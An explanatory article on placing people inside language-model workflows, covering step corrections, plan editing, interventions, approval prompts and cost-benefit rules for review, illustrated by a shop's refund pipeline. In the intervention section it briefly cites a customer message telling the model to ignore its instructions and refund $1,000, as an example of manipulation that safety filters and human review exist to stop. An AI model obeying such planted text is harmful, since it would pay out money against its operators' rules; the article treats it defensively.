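# Putting people inside language-model workflows: feedback, intervention, pausing and resuming, and the cost to the person

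## What it means to make a person part of a workflow

A language-model workflow is a sequence of model calls and tool actions that carries a task from request to result. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text; each such exchange is a model call. Companies use these workflows to answer customers, write software and search documents. A person can take part at almost any point by correcting a step, changing the plan, approving an action, answering a question or taking over the work. This is usually called "human in the loop". The person may catch errors or supply knowledge that the model lacks, but people are slower than software, and their attention runs out.

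### Workflows, agents, runs and traces

Developers disagree about what "workflow" means. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which programmers have fixed the order of the steps in code. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* applies it to any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, whether a programmer or a model picks the steps. The wider sense is more useful here because a person can be part of either kind of system.

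An agent is a language model that chooses its own next actions and carries them out with tools. The difference between an agent and a fixed sequence of steps matters mostly for where the person goes. In a fixed sequence, a designer can put someone between steps two and three. Nobody can predict how many steps an agent will take, so the designer has to bring the person in for a certain kind of action, such as every payment, or when the model gets stuck.

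A tool call is a request written by the model for an action outside itself, such as running a command or sending an email. The request names the tool and gives the details, and ordinary software then executes it and passes the result back. Because the model doesn't execute the request itself, the software can hold it until a person has reviewed and approved it.

A run is one execution of a workflow or agent on one task. OpenAI describes an agent's run as a loop in which the model responds, the software executes any tool calls, and the results go back to the model, until an exit condition ends the loop. Exit conditions include a final answer, an error, and a limit on the number of turns.

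The trace is a readable record of a run, including the plan, steps, actions, stated reasons and results. Commercial tools already keep most of this by default. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a page of developer documentation, lists what its dashboard stores for each step, including the input, the output, the duration and whether the step succeeded. In its example run, an agent and two helper agents worked for 1 minute 37 seconds, produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and used 252,468 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models wrote only about 2,700 of those tokens and read the rest, some of it probably several times. So a reviewer can skim what an agent wrote fairly quickly, but checking it against what the agent read is much more work.

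In that system, the trace appears only after the agent has finished its turn, while a separate stream of live events shows progress during the turn. Someone who wants to stop a mistake before it happens needs the live stream. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends the trace for finding out afterwards what went wrong in a single run and for collecting examples to test the system on.

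### A refund in five steps

A shop that sells kitchen equipment online might use a language model to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for the money back.

| Step | What does the work | What the trace might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the complaint | Model call | Blender, damaged on arrival, customer wants a refund |
| 2. Look up the order | Tool call to the order database | $120, delivered 12 days ago |
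| 3. Decide | Model call, with the shop's refund policy in the instructions | Full refund, because the customer reported damage within 30 days |
| 4. Draft the reply | Model call | The text of an email |
| 5. Pay | Tool call to the payment system | $120 to the customer's card; reply sent |

The shop could instead give an agent the policy and the two tools and let the model decide the order of the work. Most runs would look about the same, though the model would occasionally add a step, such as requesting a photograph.

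Each step takes the previous steps' output as its input, so an early error affects the later steps. If the model misreads the complaint as one about late delivery, the database will still return the right order, but the decision will probably be a refusal, and the model will draft a polite, fluent email explaining it. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) lists such cascading errors among the problems that a workflow itself creates, rather than those that come from a weak model. The mistake is easy to fix at step 1, but the email at step 4 is well written, so its reader has no particular reason to suspect the first step.

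Also, nothing leaves the shop until step 5, so the worst outcome before then is that somebody has to redo the work.

### What a person can contribute

In low-level feedback, a person corrects the output of one step. For example, a clerk at the shop changes "late" to "damaged" in the summary from step 1, or strikes out a sentence in the draft reply that promises a free replacement. The run then continues from the corrected version. The clerk only needs to see that one output and know what it should have been. The correction applies only to that run, so later runs can make the same mistake unless somebody changes the instructions or the model.

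High-level guidance is a person's direction on goals, plan or method, from which the model works out the steps. The shop's manager might write that customers with broken goods should be offered a replacement before a refund, or that nobody needs to photograph an item worth less than $200. A person can give this guidance in the instructions before the run, or early in the run, once the model has proposed a plan. One sentence can change steps 3, 4 and 5 in every later run. But the model has to interpret that sentence, and a vague one can cause errors in every run.

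*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that gives this kind of guidance its own place on the screen. The system shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps that the user can edit, and it starts work only after the user accepts the plan. In one example, a user asks it to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear, and searching Amazon would be a reasonable plan, but the model lacks the information that the charger is officially sold only on Microsoft's own site. A user who knows this can change that step before accepting the plan.

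Intervention is a person stopping, redirecting or taking over a run that is under way. At the shop, it fits most naturally at step 5. A clerk sees a payment request for $1,200 on a $120 order, stops the run, and either sends it back to step 3 or makes the payment by hand. A wrong payment can also result from deliberate manipulation. OpenAI illustrates its safety filters with a message in which a customer tells the model to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Text like that comes in with the complaint at step 1, and if the filters miss it, the payment is the last point at which a person can stop it. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the run at any moment, operate the agent's web browser directly and then hand it back. In one scenario, an employee interrupts the booking of a shuttle bus to pick a different seat.

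These kinds of input overlap. "Don't refund the delivery charge" is low-level feedback when a clerk writes it on one draft and high-level guidance when it goes into the standing instructions. An intervention usually includes one or the other, because whoever stops a run has to say what should happen instead. An answer to a question from the model can also be either kind. Answering "which of the two orders does she mean?" corrects one step, while answering "do we refund items bought on sale?" sets a policy.

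An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. Refusing is an intervention, but allowing the action leaves the result as it would have been with nobody there. An approval is therefore valuable only if the person would have refused a worse action.

### Where the idea comes from

The question of how much to leave to the machine long predates language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. It is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level 10 it also decides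 whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

The shop's payment step is easy to place on this scale. It is at level 5 if a clerk has to click "yes", level 6 if there is a ten-minute delay with a cancel button, and level 7 if there is a list of the day's refunds at closing time. The workflow as a whole has no single level, because the shop can reasonably leave the reading of complaints entirely to the model and still hold every payment for a clerk. The scale also measures only who has authority over an action, so it has no obvious place for other contributions, such as those of the manager who rewrites the refund policy.

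Engineers in the same field distinguished sharing control, where human and computer work on one task at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. The operator of one experimental robot arm of the period entered a string of commands, let the computer execute them, and could interrupt by pressing a stop button or pulling the control stick. An agent with a pause button uses essentially the same arrangement.

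Some thirty years later, programmers began to use people as components of their programs. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, a program could post a question and wait for a stranger to answer it. *TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, let a programmer call on a worker like any other function. A typical human step cost 1 to 10 cents and took between 30 seconds and an hour. TurKit stored each answer so that a program that crashed could restart without paying or waiting for the same answers again.

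Anyone adding a human reviewer to a language-model workflow should allow for the reviewer's errors, as with any other step. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) put a crowd of workers inside a word processor to shorten and proofread text, and found that roughly 30% of the results on open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did the least they could to get paid, such as one who corrected a single character in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, such as one who was asked to reword a phrase and pasted in a string of synonyms. To address this, the researchers split the job among three groups of workers. One group marked the passages that needed work, another proposed rewrites, and a third voted out the bad ones. These were anonymous workers on piece rates, and a trained clerk will surely do better, but will still make some errors.

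*AI Chains (2021)* applied the crowdsourcing pattern to language models, replacing the workers with model calls, and a large literature followed from 2022 onward. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the two traditions across 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing and 39 on language models. Both traditions allow for a user who guides or revises the work, but a smaller share of the language-model papers gave the user a role. They guess that this is because crowdsourcing research developed among specialists in human-computer interaction, while work on chains focused more on benchmark scores. Their survey stops in August 2023. Still, the user's role seems to have shrunk when models replaced the workers, and later systems such as Magentic-UI had to restore it.

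### Supervising a run and labelling data

In machine learning, "human in the loop" also often refers to people who label training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several sources. In aviation, the human is the operator who prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human is the person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person whose responses help train the model.

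Suppose the shop hires someone to mark 5,000 old refund decisions as right or wrong, and a developer uses the marks to adjust the model. No customer is waiting for those marks, one mistake among thousands has little effect, and any benefit comes with the next version of the model. At step 5, by contrast, the model doesn't change, one customer's refund depends on the clerk's answer, and a careless "yes" pays out money that afternoon.

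The same click can serve both purposes if the shop keeps its clerks' decisions and later trains the model on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor supervision. A clerk who approves everything without reading it would produce thousands of examples in which whatever the model did is labeled correct.

### What a human step buys and what it costs

Each human step may improve the result, but it also takes time and attention. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe designers pursuing quality within limits on effort, waiting time and expense. As an invented example, if the shop gets 400 refund requests a day and each takes 90 seconds to check, review takes ten hours of work. If the model gets 20 of the 400 wrong and the clerks catch half of those, each wrong refund they stop takes an hour of review. That hour is well worth spending for a $3,000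 oven, but may not be for a $120 blender. Review also makes customers with valid claims wait longer for their money.

The catch rate is the least certain number in that calculation because it depends on the state of the person. A clerk is unlikely to read the 400th request of the day as carefully as the first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills that supervision requires. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

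The evidence so far on whether adding a person helps is mixed. Mozannar and colleagues, who favour human involvement, cite randomised trials in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot made programmers more productive. They also cite many studies in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because the people relied on the machine too much or too little. They caution that agents differ from the systems in much of this earlier work because a run can last for hours and its actions can be irreversible. I expect these differences to increase both the benefit and the burden of involving a person, who could prevent larger losses but would have more to read.

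Magentic-UI's rule was to interrupt the user as little as possible, and only for clarification or for help after the other agents had failed. Its developers chose the wording of the rule by informal trial because they had no data showing when an interruption is the right choice.

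## Deciding which steps need a person

A designer can calculate how good a reviewer must be for a check to be worthwhile, even without data on when to interrupt. The calculation uses seven quantities, shown here with invented values for the payment step at the kitchen shop.

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the step is wrong | 5% |
| L | Loss if the error passes | $200 |
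| c | Catch rate: the share of wrong items that the reviewer stops | 60% |
| R | Cost of repairing an error that the reviewer catches | $10 |
| f | Rate of false alarms: the share of correct items that the reviewer stops | 2% |
| F | Cost of each false alarm | $10 |
| a | Cost of one review, including the clerk's time and the customer's wait | $3 |

### The cost-benefit rule

Without a check, the shop loses p·L on an average request, which is $10 here. With a check, it pays a on every request. When the step is wrong, it also pays R if the clerk notices and L if the clerk doesn't, which averages p·(c·R + (1 − c)·L). When the step is right, the clerk sometimes stops it anyway, at an average cost of (1 − p)·f·F. Subtracting the cost with a check from the cost without one shows that the check pays when

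p·c·(L − R) > a + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the price of reviewing. At the shop, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × $190, or $5.70, and the right side is $3 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $10, or $3.19, so the check saves about $2.50 per request. If the clerk catches only 14% of wrong refunds, the left side falls to $1.33 and the shop loses money by reviewing. The break-even catch rate is about 0.34, so the shop can't tell whether review is worthwhile without measuring how many errors the clerk stops. The answer also depends on how often the model is wrong. The break-even error rate is about 2.8% of refunds if the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones, and about 12% if the clerk catches 14%.

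Factories have for decades used a simpler version of this rule, which assumes that the inspector catches every defect and raises no false alarms. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it as the "all-or-none rule" of the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory inspects every part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Otherwise it inspects none. In one example, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting $17.76 on the 60 circuits in each set. In another, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction, and a mistake cost $500 to correct. One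 transaction in a thousand was wrong, which was enough to justify checking them all.

Deming's answer is to inspect all the parts in a batch or none, because each has the same chance of being bad. Refund requests differ, so the shop can review those for ovens and skip those for blenders. If the clerks don't have time for every worthwhile review, they also need to prioritize. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose multiplying the chance that an item is wrong by how fixable it is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of the review. They simulated this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone selected almost as many wrong answers as their method did, but only about 43 were correctable from the evidence at hand, compared with 102 under their method.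 However, their method left more of the severe errors unreviewed. Fixability probably matters less for payments, because a clerk can refuse a suspicious refund without knowing the right amount.

A cheap automatic screen can also select which items the clerk sees. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses such a screen placed in front of a more expensive reviewer, which in that system is another language model. The screen saves money if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. If a screen flags 80% of the shop's wrong refunds and 10% of the correct ones, the clerk reads 13.5% of requests, and the average cost of review falls from $3 to about 41 cents per request. One wrong refund in five never reaches the clerk, but if the clerk still catches 60% of the errors that do, the net saving rises from about $2.50 to about $4.10 per request, before subtracting the cost of the screen.

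### Acting, asking and doing nothing

The rule covers a choice between checking and not checking, but software can often do nothing instead. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should act, ask or do nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

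Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, to each of four cases: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the action or didn't. The expected utility of acting, or of not acting, is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and H the harm of acting when the user doesn't, each compared with doing nothing. The program should act when acting has the higher expected utility, which is when the probability that the user wants the action is above H / (H + B).

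If the program can also ask the user, it needs a second threshold for the probability that the user wants the action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Asking is the best choice in the middle range because it is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than simply doing what the user wanted.

The same method works for refunds. Suppose that paying a refund that isn't due costs the shop $200, not paying one that is due costs $40 in goodwill, and asking a clerk costs $3 and always produces the right answer. If the software can only pay or wait, it should pay when the refund is at least 83% likely to be due. If it can also ask, it should wait when the likelihood is below 7.5%, ask between 7.5% and 98.5%, and pay above that. The range for asking is this wide because asking costs so little; if asking cost more than about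 $33, the software should never do it.

The upper threshold is essentially the cost-benefit rule again. If the software pays without asking above 98.5%, a person checks whenever the chance of error exceeds 1.5%. The rule gives 1.6% for a perfect reviewer because it also counts the $10 repair. With a clerk who catches 60% of errors, the software should pay without asking from about 97.2%.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. It is lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help, and on a large screen, because an unwanted window covers less of it. LookOut let users set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly.

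All this depends on a usable probability. LookOut's estimate came from a classifier first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. A language model's estimate of its own uncertainty is harder to rely on.

### How errors accumulate

If each of twenty steps succeeds 98% of the time, all twenty succeed together only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a run can be before its chance of success falls to a given level, by dividing the logarithm of that level by the logarithm of the step accuracy. For a 50% chance of success, a run can have about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the possible length.

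The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. The last assumption is too pessimistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors made by agents working on websites and in desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. If agents corrected half their errors, the chance of finishing twenty steps correctly would rise from 67% to 82%. A person who steps in at the first sign of trouble will therefore often fix something the agent was about to fix anyway. But recovering from only some errors didn't help much. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

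Recovery also depends on the agent getting some sign of an error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they often missed details and later steps when no error message prompted them. A $120 refund to the wrong customer produces no error message, because the payment system accepts it as a normal refund. A reviewer is therefore likely to add more at the refund step than at a step where the software would report a failure.

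Step accuracy isn't constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of a group answering without written reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. The longer lists of data in the request seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

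Researchers have also tried to infer the pattern from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. In February 2026, Ord withdrew that proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk declines during a task. Zhao then showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same declining curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising, so the curves can't establish how the risk changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption and reports that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. The 67% is likewise best used as a first estimate, to be replaced with one from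 the shop's own records.

### Early, midway or at the end

Even when errors build up over a chain of AI steps, one check at the end can cost less than several along the way, at least when reruns are cheap. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which a person checks only the final result and the AI repeats the whole chain until that result is right. The expected cost of checking is the cost of one check divided by the product of the steps' success rates. For twenty steps at 98% and $3 a check, it is $4.49. Adding a check after step ten means fewer repeats, but at least two checks are now needed, and the total rises to $7.34. On this formula, a midpoint check lowers the expected cost of checking only if each half fails more often than it succeeds, which at 98% takes about 35 steps per half.

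That comparison leaves out the cost of the AI's own work. With one check at the end, the AI runs about 30 steps on average before it gets everything right, compared with 24.5 when there is also a check at the midpoint. The midpoint check therefore saves money if each step costs more than about 52 cents in computing and waiting. That is a lot for a step that reads an email, but not for one that takes an agent an hour.

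The model also assumes that the person recognises every failure, and some of its more surprising results depend on this. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, the AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a human could do that step quickly. Yet in the fastest plan the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the last, which takes 15.6 units of time against 35.4. The whole chain succeeds on about 26% of attempts. If the reviewer caught only 60% of the failures, more than half of the accepted results would be wrong.

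The weakness of an early check is that most errors haven't happened yet. If all twenty steps are equally risky, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors at step 1 raises the run's chance of success from 66.8% to 67.6%. An early check is worth more when the first step is unusually error-prone or its errors do unusual damage, and there is some evidence that its errors do more damage than most. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were next, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Faults in the middle steps did the least harm, except where one step combined the output of several others. Their system places its checks in that order. The experiment didn't measure how often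 faults occur, and the system's checkers are language models rather than people.

Early errors can also be hard to see in the final output, as when a polite refusal rests on a misread complaint. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in long runs, where a mistake as small as a missing filter can shape all the later work. A reviewer at the end will catch a smaller share of these errors. For the shop, a single check just before payment covers all the earlier steps, provided the clerk reads the customer's complaint and not just the model's summary of it. A second check at step 1 makes sense if misread complaints cause many of the wrong refunds.

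### Actions that nobody can undo

Reversibility affects the rule by changing L. Suppose the shop could recall any wrong payment for $15 and always noticed in time. Catching an error beforehand would then save only $5, so the check would cost $3.19 and prevent 15 cents of loss. Making an action reversible can therefore be a better investment than reviewing it. For example, the shop could hold payments overnight, and an agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them.

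Irreversibility is itself a reason for a check, because the estimates in the rule may be wrong. If the shop underestimates the error rate on a reversible action, it can use the complaints it receives to correct both the refunds and the estimate. When an action is irreversible, the first sign of a bad estimate may be a loss that nobody can recover. A designer should list the actions that can't be undone and put a check before each one, even where the rule slightly favors omitting it. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) takes a similar approach, weighing the benefit of human guidance against the person's time but separately setting a minimum reliability for each task according to its risk.

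Common practice seems to be looser. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflow files from n8n, a platform for connecting software services, and found that most workflows pass the model's output to outside services without an explicit human step. One exception processes invoices and messages a person on Slack about ambiguous cases. The files record only how the workflows were designed, so the study couldn't measure how often the missing step led to harm.

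When a step is reversible, the run also doesn't have to wait for the reviewer. Ro and colleagues' system continues with later steps while a checker works, and goes back if the checker finds a problem. This cut running time by up to 48.7%. The shop's model could likewise draft the email while a clerk reviews the decision, as long as it stops before sending the email or the money. Horvitz recommended a related approach, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

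### Where the rule fails

The most common problem is that nobody knows p, the error rate. *Jev-LiteMAS* points out that it has to come from records of real work, because the makers of a test set with planted errors choose how many it contains. A small sample may not show whether a check is worthwhile. If a clerk audits 100 refunds and finds 5 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which includes the break-even point of 2.8%. Finding 50 errors in 1,000 narrows the range to about 4% to 7%, and the check clearly pays. The estimate also goes out of date when the model, the instructions or the customers change. Deming's rule likewise applies only while the defect rate is stable, so even a factory that has stopped inspecting has to keep testing a few parts.

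Very low error rates are especially hard to estimate. Ord compares two standard curves that fit the data on AI agents about equally well. The task length that an agent can complete with 99% reliability is 20 times as long under one curve as under the other.

Correlated errors cause a different problem. Two clerks who each catch 60% of wrong refunds would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if the same persuasive emails fooled both. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) raises this problem for systems in which one language model judges another's output, and recommends adding fixed checks against the source documents, which don't share the models' blind spots. Errors can also be correlated across runs. An error rate of 5% could mean that one refund in twenty is wrong every day, or that on one day in twenty a faulty policy update makes every refund wrong.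 The rule gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second, a clerk who read five refunds each morning would catch nearly all the damage with a fraction of the work.

The rule is least useful for rare, very large losses. Suppose a certain mistake would cost the shop $1 million and hasn't occurred in 10,000 runs. That record is consistent with a probability as high as 3 in 10,000 per run, or as low as one in a million. If a person catches 60% of these mistakes, checking each run is worth about $180 in the first case and 60 cents in the second. These averages also don't account for the fact that a small shop wouldn't survive the loss. And a clerk who has approved thousands of harmless requests may well approve the disastrous one too. A fixed limit in the payment software, such as refusing any refund larger than the order, is cheaper and works the same way on every request.

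### Recording the choice

After deciding where people belong in a workflow, a designer needs to record the decision in a form that others can read. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's older scale ranks what the computer may do with an action.

| Level and role | What the user does | Control the system must provide | At the shop |
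|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only on request or after approval | A clerk handles the refund and asks for a draft reply |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Handover in both directions, and a shared view of progress | A clerk judges the damage while the agent looks up the order |
| 3. Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences, and requests changes | Ways to give fuller feedback than yes or no | The agent asks how to treat an unusual complaint, then continues |
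| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and approves consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | A clerk approves each payment |
| 5. Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off switch | A manager reads the list of refunds at closing time |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, contained job. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since a better model lowers p but leaves L unchanged. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the five levels beside a scale based on the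 agent's role. The AI is a "consultant" at level 2 of that scale, whereas the user is the consultant at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, so a record of an agent's level should name the scale as well as the number.

A single level is too coarse for most workflows. The shop might reasonably run the first four steps at level 5 and the payment at level 4, and an average would describe neither. It is more useful to record a level for each kind of action, along with the date and the estimates of p, L and c behind it. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar on a larger scale, with an outside body certifying the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new environment.

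One proposed way to set the level of human involvement is to test the agent first with no help, then with approvals, then with advice, until it reaches a chosen success rate. This would show the least involvement the agent needs to do well enough, but not whether that involvement is worth the person's time, because the test measures neither the demands on the person nor the size of the losses when the agent fails.

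## Correcting individual steps and editing the plan

Someone who disagrees with a model's work can correct the output of one step (low-level feedback) or change the plan (high-level guidance). Developers first built tools for correcting steps, when models could reliably do only small pieces of a task. Tools for editing plans came later, when agents began to carry out many steps on their own.

### Editing an intermediate output

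A chain is a sequence of model calls in which each call uses the output of an earlier one. That output is ordinary text, so a person can edit it before the next call uses it. The interface in *AI Chains* shows the text in a box for this purpose. One example starts with a blunt paragraph about an imaginary presenter called Alex, who puts too much text on the slides, wanders between topics and ignores the audience. The first step splits the paragraph into three problems. The second suggests improvements for each problem in a separate call, and the last combines everything into a friendly review. A user who dislikes the suggestion "read outlines" can replace it with "emphasize main points", and the last step will write the review from the new wording.

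Users could also rewrite the instructions for a step, or add, remove and reconnect steps. They could correct an output by typing over it, but had to switch to an editing mode before changing the connections, because those changes could affect the whole chain.

An edit affects only later steps. If the clerk at the kitchen shop changes "late" to "damaged" in the summary of a complaint, the software can keep the order record but has to redo the decision and the email, which both depend on the summary. If the clerk corrects only the email, the decision is still a refusal, and the email promises a refund that the customer never gets. A person who spots an error in a late output should trace it back to the step where it began, correct it there, and rerun whatever depends on that step.

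*AI Chains* tested the interface on 20 employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning experts. Each person worked on either Alex's review or a set of at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a ready-made chain and once with a single text box. Both interfaces used the same Google model, LaMDA. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's result in 85% and 80% of the pairs. People took an average of 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with the text box, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

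The chain also changed how people worked. They reran the model without changing anything, hoping for a better answer, 36% of the time with the chain, compared with 51% with the text box. With the chain, they were also more likely to adjust the model's text (77% of the time, compared with 41%) and less likely to delete it or write their own. For example, some flashcard users removed topics unrelated to travel so that the later steps wouldn't write sentences about them.

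It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the editing. The chain divided the task into smaller pieces and let people correct them, while the text box did neither. The division alone could explain much of the improvement, since four of the ten flashcard users treated the text box as a translator and wrote all the English sentences themselves, so their cards covered fewer topics. A third condition, with the chain but no editing, would have separated the two effects. The raters also chose the result that better met the task's goals, which isn't the same as checking whether the French was correct.

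Nine of the 20 users found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one entry would affect the final result.

### Repairing the step

Repairing the step that produced a wrong output, rather than only correcting the output, can fix later runs too. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine for doing this at Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. A developer starts with a simple chain and runs it on questions with known correct answers. They then open the traces of the failures, find the step that went wrong, rewrite it and run the questions again. Ought built a trace viewer for this called ICE, which displays all the model calls in a run as a tree, with the inputs and outputs of each.

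In one case, the chain had to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The original version first picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper, then answered from it. It misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. The traces showed that the first step had missed the clearest passage every time, so rewriting the instructions for the second step would have helped little. The developers instead had the model look for evidence in each paragraph and combine the findings.

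They repeated the routine on other tasks and measured accuracy on test questions that they had held back during development:

| Task | Test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language technology | 100 | 38% | 69% |

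The placebo descriptions improved from 5 correct out of 20 to 13, but that figure is rough because the sample is so small. For the third task, the developers compared six modified chains on the test questions and reported the best, which may make the 70% slightly too high. But the same design also did best on the language-technology papers, a subject it wasn't built for, which is some evidence that the repairs weren't just fitted to one set of questions.

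Correcting a step's output by hand can also show which steps are worth improving. On the third task, Reppert and colleagues replaced the paragraphs chosen by the first step with the correct ones and left the second step unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so better selection could help a lot, but the remaining errors came from the second step. The shop could run the same test by correcting the summaries of 100 old complaints and counting how many more refund decisions come out right.

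The traces also showed that an elaborate set of calls, which the developers had added to list the groups in each trial and look for a placebo group, contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, almost as many as the finished chain, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They used models from 2021 and 2022. A current model can read a whole paper in one call, so it may not need a separate step to pick out paragraphs. The people in Ought's study were developers with an answer key, which a clerk handling a live refund doesn't have.

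The difference between correcting an output and repairing the step that produced it still matters. Suppose the shop's model misreads ten complaints a day and wrongly refuses a refund each time, and a clerk corrects six of these refusals and misses four. If a developer halves the error rate by rewriting the instructions for step 1, the clerk makes three fewer corrections a day, which saves only a few minutes. But the repair also prevents two refusals that the clerk would have missed. If each would have lost the shop $40 in goodwill, the repair saves $80 a day, so a day's work on the instructions would probably pay for itself within a couple of weeks. The developer should also rerun old cases that the model got right, since new instructions can introduce new errors.

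### Choosing what people should edit

A designer who divides a task into steps must also choose which ones to show to a person. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sort the steps in the 107 papers they reviewed by function. A step can generate something new, evaluate it, improve it, focus on part of the material, divide the work, or merge several results. In those papers, human workers were good at judging overall structure and quickly spotting the odd item out. Models seemed better at producing varied ideas, and first impressions influenced them less. This suggests letting the model write and the person evaluate, although models have improved greatly since those studies.

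People and models both handle long texts badly. People concentrate on the beginning and end, and models can ignore large parts. A reviewer is therefore more likely to notice a wrong word in a two-line summary than in a two-page report.

Crowdsourcing projects often gave the same job to several workers and compared the answers. A chain can do the same with several model calls and use agreement among the answers as a check. At the shop, the model could summarise each complaint three times, and a clerk would see only the complaints where the summaries disagreed. Different people naturally bring different views, but a model may give essentially the same answer each time, so the designer has to create variety by changing the instructions, using different models or increasing the randomness of the output. Even then, all three summaries may contain the same mistake, and the clerk would not see that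 complaint.

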